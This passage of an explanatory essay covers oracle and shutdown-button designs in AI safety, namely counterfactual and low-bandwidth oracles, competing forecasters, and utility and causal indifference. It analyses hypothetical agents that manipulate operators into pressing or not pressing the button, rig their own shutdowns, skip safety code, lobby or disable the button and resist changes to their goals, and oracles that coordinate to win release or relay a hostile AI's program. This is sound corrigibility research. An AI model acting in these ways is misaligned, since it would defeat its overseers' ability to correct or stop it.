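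Medicine has a close counterpart in the holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors don't receive a risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If researchers update the score using patients whose doctors have already acted on it, they may underestimate the risk, because many high-risk patients took aspirin. Using data from the holdout set avoids this bias, but doctors judge less accurately which of those patients need aspirin, so more of them fall ill.

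If N is the number of patients and n the size of the holdout set, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N - n),$$

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n held-out cases. Suppose k₁ is 1, k₂(n) is 0.5 + 50/n, and there are 10,000 patients. Holding out 100 patients costs 10,000 in total, because a score based on so few cases is no better than none. Holding out 5,000 costs 7,550. The best choice is 1,000, at a cost of 5,950.

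Under assumptions about how quickly risks change and scores improve, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the extra loss from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a holdout set. If researchers never update the score, or update it on patients whose doctors used it, the loss grows at least in proportion to N. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a holdout set, because doctors decide whom to leave untreated, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

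## How can an oracle scored on unread answers still be exploited?

An ideal reward-maximizing oracle gains nothing by influencing events through its own answer, because it earns a score only when nobody reads that answer. But hiding that answer does not remove other influences on events, including other oracles' answers and anything that other machines write.

### Answers from other oracles

Take the company with a base profit of 6, whose profit becomes 4.2 plus 0.6 times any forecast that investors read. A first counterfactual oracle answers 6. Another developer then runs a second one on the same question. When the random device hides the second oracle's answer, investors have still read the first oracle's 6, so the company makes 7.8, and the second oracle scores best by answering 7.8. If investors switch to each new oracle in turn, the answers climb to 8.88, 9.53 and beyond, just as they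 do under repeated retraining on published profits. The nth oracle in this chain answers

$$10.5 - 4.5 \times 0.6^{\,n-1},$$

so the tenth answers 10.45. Each oracle is right about the world in which its own answer stays hidden, yet the chain approaches the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, which the erasures should have ruled out.

The oracles don't have to take turns. Suppose two run at once, and each has its own device that hides 1 answer in 100. When one answer disappears, investors still read the other 99 times in 100. If both oracles give the same answer o, it must satisfy

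$$o = 0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times (4.2 + 0.6\,o),$$

which gives about 10.39. If a single device hides both answers together, the solution is 6 again. That repair works only if every developer with an influence on these investors shares the device, and each erasure then leaves all their customers without a forecast.

A single user can cause the same problem by asking again. E₁ and E₂ denote the erasures of a first and a second oracle's answers. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the first oracle reports E(F | E₁), the expected profit when nobody reads the first answer. The user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit when nobody reads either answer. If she always asks a second oracle after an erasure, but never a third, the second oracle answers 6. She reads this answer 99 times in 100, and the profit is then 7.8. The first oracle can predict this, so it answers 7.78. If she instead keeps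 asking until an answer isn't erased, she always ends up reading a forecast, and identical oracles all answer 10.5.

So the user must not repeat a question after an erasure, however badly she needs the answer. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the design, one reader suggested a way to allow repeated questions: have the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread. Armstrong replied that if each erasure has probability ε, a run of n erasures has probability εⁿ and would probably make the user behave very strangely. If ε is 1 in 100 and there are three questions, the oracle would base every answer on a one-in-a-million case. He would rather make erasures rarer than allow repeated questions.

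### Text from a hostile AI

A profit forecast is a number, but some of the most useful questions call for long texts, such as next year's best posts on an AI safety forum. Suppose the device erases the oracle's answer, and during the following year a hostile AI escapes from an unrelated laboratory and writes a popular post containing a program that would rebuild it. An accurate oracle with no hostile aim would predict that post. In the 99 cases out of 100 where no erasure occurs, people read the post a year early and may run the program.

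If people in the erased world go on using other oracles, the danger can come from much further ahead. Suppose the hostile AI appears in year 10:

1. An oracle consulted in year 9 predicts the AI's post, and people read the prediction.
2. The program takes over in year 9 and writes a post of its own.
3. An oracle consulted in year 8 predicts that post, and the relay continues back to the present.

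If a hostile AI has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any given year, readers of a single one-year forecast face a 1 percent risk, while readers of an unbroken relay of ten such forecasts face a 9.6 percent risk.

One proposed repair is a waiting period in which everybody stops using oracles for N days after the device erases an answer about events N days ahead. Nothing from beyond those N days can then reach the world that the oracle describes, so only the last step of the relay remains. Otherwise, people can use oracles as often as they like. Customers could insure against the occasional waiting period, but the rule needs worldwide compliance, and the temptation to break it grows with the value of the forecasts. The rule also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that appears within the N days, and it might even make one more likely if safety researchers depend on oracles.

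Another precaution is to have the oracle generate many possible texts and show people only a summary that no single text can change by much. This is the idea behind differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. Such a summary can estimate how many posts will discuss a subject, but it can't provide a whole post.

It is disputed whether a hostile AI would try this. In its own world the erasure has already happened, so its message helps only a copy in a world where people read the answer. The choice resembles "counterfactual mugging", a thought experiment in which you lose a coin toss and the person who tossed the coin asks you for money. Had you won, they would have paid you a larger sum, but only if you were the sort of person who pays after losing. An AI that cares only about consequences from its present situation onwards would refuse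 to pay, while one that carries out whatever plan looked best before the toss would pay.

For the second kind of AI, let the message cost c, succeed with probability q and bring a benefit g if it succeeds. Sending it is worthwhile if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q\,g > \varepsilon\,c.$$

When ε is 1 in 100, the possible benefit counts 99 times as much as the loss. Making erasures rarer, as Armstrong prefers, therefore makes the message more attractive. The loss may also be tiny, because an AI that already controls its world gives up almost nothing by writing a forum post. It seems unwise to rely on the AI to refuse.

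### Coordination without communication

Oracles may also help one another without exchanging any messages. A comment on *Oracle paper* considers a set K of answers that would persuade people to release an oracle, which would then free all the others. An oracle can't affect what earlier oracles answered. But if they reason as it does, its own choice of an answer from K is evidence that one of them chose such an answer too, and may be about to free it before it shuts down. With K* for the event that an earlier oracle gave an answer from K, and O(K) for the event that this one does, trouble may follow if

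$$P(K^* \mid O(K)) > P(K^*).$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 after an erasure, which happens 1 time in 100, so honesty is worth 0.009 on average. A dangerous answer from K scores nothing, but release is worth 1, and the oracle estimates that choosing from K raises its chance of release from zero to 2 percent. The dangerous answer is therefore worth 0.02, more than the honest one. The frequency of erasures now affects the comparison because it scales the reward for honesty but not the reward for release. Erasing 3 answers in 100 would raise the value of honesty to 0.027 and restore the right choice, but three times as many answers would be missing.

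An oracle that considers only the effects of its answer would ignore this evidence about its predecessors. But to build one, designers must control how the system reasons about its choices as well as what it is rewarded for.

### Strange silences and weak scorers

Even a lone oracle can mislead people if erasing its answer creates an unusual situation. Investors who expect a forecast every morning may take a missing one as bad news. If their nervousness cuts the company's profit from 6 to 4, the oracle learns to answer 4. If the company then publishes that forecast and investors react as usual, its profit is 6.6. The company could make missing forecasts less alarming by also skipping them on ordinary days, but then investors would get even fewer forecasts.

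During an erasure, only the automatic scorer reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the scorer. If it has a bug, a long answer might exploit the bug to get full marks, and people wouldn't notice because they aren't allowed to look at the answer. People would then read the same answer whenever no erasure occurred.

The safest scorer is a very simple program, such as one that records the true outcome before it opens the answer and then calculates the distance between the two numbers. Judging whether a predicted essay resembles the real one takes a more complicated program with more room for error, so limiting the scorer to simple comparisons rules out many of the questions that make the oracle valuable.

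### Limiting the oracle to safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read every answer, and the oracle gets its reward once the outcome is clear. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or all messages too short to be dangerous. A five-bit answer has only 32 possible values, so a hostile AI could hardly fit a program into it.

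If the list contains companies and the question is which will do best, the reward can depend on the rank r(o) that the named company o achieves:

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

An oracle choosing from a list of 26 companies scores 1 for naming the eventual winner and 0 for naming the worst performer. But people read the answer, so it can affect which company wins. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Suppose the companies' base profits run from 0 to 25. If being named adds half a point to a company's profit, only the company at 25 can win, so the question is top answer preserving. If being named adds 5 points, any of the five companies from 21 to 25 will win if the oracle names it. The short list limits what the oracle can say, but still lets it choose among five self-confirming answers.

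Splitting a long answer between oracles brings back the coordination problem. Suppose five-bit messages are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The user asks two oracles for five bits each. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the user can't judge one half without the other, she has to read the full message before either oracle is rewarded, and that message may persuade her to release the oracles.

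Suppose an honest half earns 0.5, release earns 1, and half of a dangerous message earns nothing on its own. Each oracle then does better by writing its half of the dangerous message if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. To prevent this, the user must check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before she starts the second. The design therefore suits only long questions that break into parts she can check separately.

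### Making forecasters compete

Forecasts usually change outcomes by changing what people do, so a forecaster can instead state what would happen under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this can make a correct forecast possible where none existed. In its epidemic example, officials act if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half, and an outbreak occurs exactly when they don't act. Any single probability is therefore wrong, but the pair "certain without action, impossible with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

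A forecaster can still steer people towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital treating patients who have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. The forecaster correctly reports the 90 percent risk without extra care, but claims the risk is even higher with it. The hospital therefore withholds the care, and the forecaster scores better than it would have for an honest report, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is 90 percent than when it is 20 percent.

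Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and pay each its own score minus the average score of the others. If people take action a, forecaster i expects

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

where p_{i,a} is its forecast for that action, q_a gives the true probabilities, n is the number of forecasters and s is the expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Choosing an action with a more predictable outcome raises every honest forecaster's score by the same amount, so nobody gains an advantage.

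Suppose the user wants an action to succeed, and action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. When the user has two forecasters, she judges each action by the more favorable of their forecasts.

| What one forecaster reports | Working alone: action taken | Working alone: expected score | Against an honest rival: action taken | Against an honest rival: expected score |
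|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | A | −0.693 | A | 0 |
| A succeeds 20% of the time | B | −0.562 | A | −0.223 |
| B succeeds 60% of the time | B | −0.815 | B | −0.253 |

A lone forecaster scores highest by understating A. If a rival reports honestly, understating A doesn't change the user's action and lowers the liar's score. Hudson proves that the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster could raise its score by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this.

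In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson let neural networks learn from their influence on a user's decisions. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen actions improved, but average accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's gains levelled off. With competition, accuracy improved both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the user's gains kept growing. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

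The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves private information to later work. The user must also describe her actions in enough detail, because if she asks about restaurants but not dishes, she can still end up with a predictable meal. Long lists of actions are manageable, since a search that repeatedly halves the options needs only ten comparisons for 1,024 of them. But the forecasters compete only over their scores, so they would again have something to gain by cooperating if a joint message could get both released.

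### Predictors with no reward to pursue

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to remove the reward for influence. Their proposed Scientist AI would estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data and get no training signal from the effects of its answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they suggest asking it how likely an event would be if its output had no effect on the world, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. The deletion is hypothetical, so people can still read every answer. But the system also can't learn from episodes in which its answer was actually erased, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on its model of the world.

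The question may not even have a definite answer. If D is the event that somebody deletes the output, the probability of Y given D is

$$P(Y \mid D) = \frac{P(Y \text{ and } D)}{P(D)}.$$

If the system is certain that people read all its answers, the probability it assigns to an outcome given that an answer goes unread is zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies its training objective. A hidden goal could then determine which number it gives. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because its answers really are erased with a known probability. For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises and having a second copy of the system check whether revealing an answer would cause harm.

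Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, intervene on the content of the answer instead of deleting it. During training, they would ask how likely Y would be if the system output q, for many values of q, whatever it would really output. For the company's profit, the correct answer is 7.8 when q is 6 and 10.5 when q is 10.5. The system can't choose a self-confirming forecast, because each question specifies q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

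*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to decide which forecast to publish. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, the program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would, it can look for the one that comes closest. The paper's safety argument covers only a single predictor and leaves interactions between several to future work, so it doesn't rule out a drift like the one from 6 to 10.5.

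In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a forecast for a world without the answer "describes the wrong world", since whoever asked has now read the answer. He proposes publishing a range. He assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never produces an outcome beyond those its individual values would produce. The range then runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-confirming forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5, and the sequence 6, 7.8, 8.88 converges to the upper end. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle has no choice to make.

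What would happen without an answer still determines which self-confirming forecast the range includes. Heitzig describes a startup where forecasts of a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success would each confirm themselves. Repeated asking leads down to 10 percent from any starting point below 80, and up to 90 percent from any point above it. If the chance with no forecast is 40 percent, the range under his assumptions is 10 to 40 percent. Anyone who could push that starting chance from just below 80 percent to just above it would change the other end of the range from 10 to 90 percent. Heitzig also considers a range that includes every self-confirming forecast, but here it would run from 10 to 90 percent, which is little help to the founder.

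## What goes wrong when the agent conditions on the button not being pressed?

A random device determines whether people read an oracle's answer, and the oracle can't influence the device. But people decide whether to press a shutdown button, and an agent may be able to persuade, deceive or obstruct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a three-step version of this problem in *Corrigibility*. The agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent observes this and acts again.

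If nobody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal utility U_N, the designers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down what they want. If somebody presses it, the agent should pursue a shutdown utility U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. The agent should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any machine or program it builds should also obey the button.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

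The simplest design gives the agent U_N if nobody presses and a fixed reward c if it shuts down after a press. Suppose that its normal work is worth 6 and that people press the button 30 percent of the time. By spending 0.5 of the value of its work, the agent can talk them down to 10 percent or provoke them up to 90 percent. Its expected scores are:

- 4.2 + 0.3c if it leaves people alone
- 4.95 + 0.1c if it talks them out of pressing
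- 0.55 + 0.9c if it provokes them

The agent therefore discourages presses if c is below 3.75 and provokes them if c is above about 6.08. If the penalty for manipulation is only 0.05, the agent leaves people alone only when c is between about 5.78 and 6.01. The easier people are to manipulate, the closer the reward must be to the value of the agent's normal work.

An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, considers this danger less serious and sees an advantage in such agents, because one that escaped human control could press its own button instead of harming anyone. But Soares and colleagues want an agent that keeps working until people decide to stop it.

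A fixed shutdown reward soon stops matching the value the agent expects from continuing, because its prospects change. Suppose the agent is working on a project that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. At the start, a shutdown reward of 6 matches the project's expected value. Once the agent learns the project's worth, it would either lose 4 from a button press if the project is worth 10, which gives it reason to resist, or gain 4 if the project is worth 2.

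### A payment that follows the agent's prospects

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a payment that adjusts to what the agent expects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that has taken action a receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

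The first term compensates the agent for the work it could have done, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If the project has an expected value of 6 and a safe shutdown is worth 1, the compensation is 5, so the agent expects 6 either way.

By the time of the press, the agent has already taken action a and can't change f(a). The only thing left to maximize is U_S, so it shuts down. Before the press, its expected utility is

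$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[U; a] ={}& P(\text{no press}; a)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] \\ &+ P(\text{press}; a)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a)\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

Substituting f(a) makes the final bracket equal to E[U_N | no press; a]. The two probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a].$$

The agent plans as if it knew that nobody would press the button. It has no incentive to change the probability of a press if the change doesn't affect its average utility in the cases where nobody presses the button.

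The algorithm printed in *Human Control* differs from this in its last line, which gives the agent its normal utility plus the payment when the button is pressed. This appears to be a slip, and the line should have the shutdown utility plus the payment, as in Soares and colleagues. With the printed objective, the agent would still do best by continuing its normal work after people asked it to stop, and the payment would subtract a shutdown utility that the agent never received.

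### Paying for a press that improves nothing

The average covers only cases where nobody presses the button, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are. The table shows the project's expected value under four patterns of pressing.

| When somebody presses the button | Average over the cases without a press | Average if an intervention rules out a press |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time, however the project turns out | 6 | 6 |
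| Exactly when the project is bad | 10 | 6 |
| 20% of the time if it is good, 90% if it is bad | 9.1 | 6 |
| 90% of the time if it is good, 20% if it is bad | 2.9 | 6 |

If presses are unrelated to the project's worth, the agent expects 6. If it arranges for somebody to press the button exactly when the project is bad, every project in the unpressed cases is good, so it expects 10. It would give up almost 4 to make this arrangement, although the project is still bad half the time. The arrangement only makes the agent shut down whenever the project is bad, which loses the 2 that a bad project would have been worth. The agent doesn't count this loss because the compensation it receives after each press brings its total up to 10.

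Soares and colleagues give a similar example with a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, which raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after tails so that people would press it.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The designers don't fully trust U_N, so they might become suspicious when the agent thinks a project has gone very well. If they press the button 90 percent of the time in those cases, the agent expects only 2.9. It can then gain about 3.1 by changing the designers' minds so that good projects no longer alarm them.

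*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) refers to a 2014 post by Benja Fallenstein about "infinite improbability drives", in which an agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press its shutdown button unless it wins. If the prize is worth 100 and the chance of winning is one in a million, the ticket's expected value is 0.0001. But when the agent conditions on the button not being pressed, it values the ticket at 100, because the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins. It acts as if pressing the button after a loss could prevent the loss.

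Conditioning was safe with effective disbelief because the agent couldn't rig the event, but it can rig a button press. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning to "managing the news", a criticism philosophers have made of evidential decision theory because it recommends the acts that would be the best news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. An intervention that rules out a press leaves the project's expected value at 6 under every pattern (last column of the table), so the agent gains nothing by arranging presses.

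### A random signal behind the button

Armstrong's original proposal avoided the exploit by attaching the payment to a random event. He imagined a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it misbehaved. The random event, such as a quantum measurement, would decide whether the explosives worked, which they nearly always would. The payment would make the AI indifferent to the result of the measurement, and would be calculated by comparing only worlds with the same history up to that point.

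The same idea can protect a shutdown button if its signal has a tiny random chance of failing. Suppose again that the agent arranges a press after every bad project. Its reward now depends on what it would get if someone pressed the button and the signal failed. A bad project is still worth only 2 in that case, so the agent expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and gains nothing by arranging the press.

But the agent now plans as if the signal will always fail after a press. Like the wristband robot that acted as if people checked every guest, it will accept terrible bets. For example, it could arrange to have its button pressed and then bet everything it owns that the signal will fail. The agent must also be unable to influence the signal. Otherwise, it could ensure that somebody always pressed the button and the signal failed only after good projects, which would raise its expectation to 10 again.

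Armstrong also warns that if the AI works out in advance that the signal can't fail, calculating the compensating reward means dividing zero by zero. Soares and colleagues' formula has the same weakness if a press is certain, because no cases without a press remain to average over.

### Shutdown accidents that cost the agent nothing

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The project would lose 0.01 of its value if the agent added code to stop the machines safely when people press the button. If people press the button and the machines keep running, the shutdown utility is −1,000 instead of 0.

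With the safe software, the payment after a press is 6 − 0 = 6. Without it, the payment is 6.01 + 1,000 = 1,006.01, so the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,006.01 = 6.01. This is more than the total of 6 it would get with the safe software, so it leaves the safety feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the saving or how terrible the accident. The same reasoning applies when the agent creates other agents or rewrites its own code.

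Arbital's *Utility indifference* aims for an AI that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself. But the compensating utility term makes the agent behave exactly like one that pursues U_N and is sure nobody will press the button, and such an agent has no reason to preserve the switch. Designers can't solve this by telling the agent to put protecting the shutdown mechanism above everything else, because it might then use enormous resources to check the mechanism again and again. They have to decide how much protection is worth the resources it requires.

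*Human Control* proves that utility indifference can produce an obedient and beneficial agent under four conditions:

- The agent's indifference leaves people alert enough to request a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.
- The agent can still obey at the end, whatever it did earlier.
- Either instruction is always possible.
- Shutting down never does harm, whatever the agent has done.

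The building site violates the second condition because the agent can no longer stop the machines by the time people press the button. Even when all four conditions hold, the proof guarantees obedience only in situations that can arise under the agent's policy.

### Compensation that comes too late

A compensatory reward can also fail because the agent calculates it at the wrong moment. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies agents that learn people's values but may have errors in their code. In one game, 1 agent in 10 has a sign error in its reward function. Half the time, the error makes the agent value an outcome at 54 when its true value to people is -50. If the agent enters a "button state", where people can tell it to shut down, its code forces it to obey.

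Suppose designers compensate the agent for a shutdown with whatever it expects from continuing once it has reached the button state. The faulty agent then gets 54 whether or not people stop it there. But it will go around the button state if that gets it 54.01, because the compensation only matches what it would get by continuing from that state.

The extra 0.01 might come from reusing the button's parts or computing power. If avoiding the button instead loses the agent 0.01, it accepts the shutdown, so people's safety depends on a trivial difference. If the faulty agent avoids the button, people lose 50 in 5 percent of games. Even if they gained the maximum of 2 in the other 95 percent, they would lose an average of 0.6 per game.

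Carey considers basing the compensation on what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, so its objective wouldn't determine what it did. Designers could make it ask people whenever its options were tied. But they would be tied whenever it could affect the probability of a shutdown, so the agent would lose much of its autonomy.

Under the utility correction proposed by Soares and colleagues, the agent also dismantles the button if doing so adds as little as 0.01 to the project's expected value.

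### Valuing both goals from the moment of the press

Koen Holtman's correction term, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, works much like the wristband robot's corrective reward. At the moment of the press, the agent compares what it could still earn from its current situation x under each goal:

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

V_N(x) is the value an agent pursuing only the normal goal could still obtain, and V_S(x) is the value an agent pursuing only the shutdown goal could obtain. Neither is an average over cases without a press, so if the agent arranges a press after a bad project, its total after the press is 2, the value the project still had. Its overall expectation stays at 6.

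Holtman tested this in the simulated car factory over 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns 2 before the button press and loses 2 after it, while an electric car here always earns 1. The agent can make 10 cars per step, or 9 petrol cars if it also lobbies people about when to press the button. Without lobbying, people press it after the sixth step. An uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the press at every level of influence Holtman tried. An agent with the new term never lobbied at any of five levels, from 0.2 to 5 time steps per attempt. It made petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones.

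The term of Soares and colleagues involved the division by zero, because the simulated agent can predict exactly when people will press. Holtman's simulator replaced the undefined value with zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. Removing the conditions from the formula helped, but a very influential agent then lobbied for an earlier press. Both goals were still evaluated from one step too early, so the 9 petrol cars from the last lobbying step were worth 18 under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal. The difference gave the agent a bonus of 36, and it lobbied for an earlier press to get that bonus as soon as possible.

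Holtman also simulated a gamble that made 20 cars if the agent won and none if it lost, with a small arm that pressed the button after a loss. With the older term, the agent gambled at every chance of winning tested, from 30 to 70 percent. With the new term, it was indifferent at 50 percent and gambled only when the odds were better than that. The arm no longer made a bad gamble attractive, but the agent still had no incentive to avoid it. Since the arm came with the gamble and required nothing extra from the agent, the agent still sometimes caused its own shutdown.

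### Where the new term needs help

An indifferent agent leaves the button alone only if tampering would lower its utility. When pressing or disabling the button reduced car production by 1 percent for one step, Holtman's agent did neither. When tampering increased production by 1 percent, the agent pressed or disabled the button.

Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to attack. A control center could regularly send the agent signed messages permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the center's secret key.

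The agent also invests as if the button will never be pressed. In one simulation, it stopped production in the last step before the press to build a better petrol line, which it never used. In another, something was going to destroy its ability to make electric cars, and the agent could have prevented this by giving up one petrol car. It didn't, and it made nothing after the tenth step.

To correct this, Holtman subtracts 10,000 from the normal reward whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could earn less than a set minimum from the current situation. With this penalty, the agent gave up the one car to keep its ability to make electric ones, and it chose a stoppable design for a second petrol line that would otherwise have kept running after the press. But the penalty wouldn't give the agent a reason to make a separate engine factory stoppable, because the shutdown goal counts only finished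 cars. For such cases, Holtman relies partly on the agent's general interest in keeping control of what it builds.

The agent protects the code that contains its shutdown goal, as long as a press is possible. The correction term in its utility function subtracts the utility that the original shutdown goal would have produced, so if the agent changed that goal and acted differently after the press, it would get less utility than the term subtracts. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues found no motive to protect the goal partly because their model keeps the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it.

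This protection has a drawback. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its correction term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then began lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function made it refuse offers of up to 5,004 cars. But a very large penalty could also make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its code from unlikely disasters, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter it.

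The agent could even exploit the hypothetical calculation. Suppose it builds a device that reads its memory and sabotages electric-car production if it finds only the shutdown goal there. The real agent's memory contains the combined objective, so the device never activates. But V_S(x) is calculated for an agent with only the shutdown goal, so the device does activate in that calculation, which lowers V_S(x) and increases the payment. When Holtman made such a device available, the agent built it and lobbied for an earlier press. He then changed the calculation so that the hypothetical agents act on one goal but still have the combined objective in memory, so the device no longer activates in the calculation either.

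## What does an agent optimize when the button press is set by intervention?

If designers rule out a press by intervention, the agent gains nothing by arranging presses after bad projects. But an agent scored only on that world would have no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Causal indifference, which *Human Control* credits to a 2016 analysis by Jessica Taylor, adds a second altered world in which the button goes down whatever anyone does. The agent chooses a policy π, which covers its work before the press and its response afterwards, to maximize

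$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_S \mid do(\text{press})].$$

The real probability of a press doesn't appear in this sum. Persuading people to press the button, or bolting a cover over it, changes neither term unless it has some other effect. If tampering has any downside and no benefit, the agent leaves the button alone.

The agent prepares for a shutdown because its early actions affect both terms. On the building site, software that stops the machines safely now scores 6 + 0 = 6, while the cheaper software scores 6.01 − 1,000 = −993.99. The agent therefore writes the safe version.

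Whether the agent includes the safety code depends on how the designers scale the two utilities. If leaving out the code raised the project's value by 2,000, the agent would leave it out. Doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling the weight on the shutdown world, so designers need a shutdown utility whose penalties are large enough for the largest projects the agent might attempt.

An agent can exploit the button even when the odds of a press are fixed. Armstrong suggested in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* that the agent could treat the button's state as independent of its action, while still conditioning on that state when it estimates the outcome. A later comment pointed out that this would bring back the lottery exploit, because the agent could have the button pressed whenever it lost the lottery.

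### A die in place of the intervention

Nobody can free a real button from all its causes, but Taylor showed how rare random events can imitate this. A hidden three-sided die lands on a with a tiny probability ε, on b with the same probability, and otherwise on a blank side. If it lands on a, a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard people push. If it lands on b, another mechanism pulls the button down. On the blank side, the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility is

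$$U = q\,[X=a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X=b]\,U_S,$$

where X is the result of the roll, q is a weight between 0 and 1, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Since the agent can't influence the die, its expected utility is

$$\varepsilon\bigl(q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]\bigr).$$

ε only scales the total, as it does with the oracle's erasures. If q is one half, the agent makes the same choices as it would under the original sum. Armstrong describes a similar arrangement with quantum events in *The best value indifference method so far*. He agreed in the comments that an agent can neither bias nor influence the arrangement.

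The agent obeys real presses even though they nearly always happen on the blank side, where its utility is zero. When it sees the button down, b is the only result that could still affect its utility, so it pursues U_S. By the same reasoning, it pursues U_N when it sees the button up.

Until then the agent keeps its options open. Suppose people can press the button only at noon. A supply contract signed at eleven would be worth 8 under U_N and −10 under U_S, because nobody could cancel it after a shutdown. A contract signed at one would be worth 7, and the agent would sign it only if the button had not been pressed. With equal weights of 1, signing early scores −2 and waiting scores 7, so the agent waits. Taylor also expects it to gather resources before the deadline, since they may help with either goal.

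The agent is also indifferent to accidents and warnings. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which independently reinvents the design, notes that the agent would ignore a hand moving towards the button and switch off only once the button was pressed. If people left the button on the floor, the agent wouldn't avoid standing on it.

Ignoring warnings of a button press can reduce what an agent earns. Suppose a fair coin determines whether people will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if a press follows, and a staple is worth 2 if there is no press. The agent would earn 2.5 on average by following the coin. But the coin gives no information about a button set by intervention, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. For the same reason, it wouldn't begin to wind down dangerous work while its operators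 were walking towards the button.

Perhaps designers shouldn't want full neutrality. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause shutdown requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. A causally indifferent agent has no motive to encourage one.

### Betting on a broken button

In both worlds that count, the intervention sets the button's state, so pushing the button doesn't change it. The agent therefore plans as if the button's state were unrelated to what people intend, which leads to the first of Taylor's two failures.

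Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that people intend to press, and somebody offers a ticket that pays 1 if they try and the button stays up. If money counts equally under both utilities and the two worlds have equal weight, the agent values the ticket at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.15.$$

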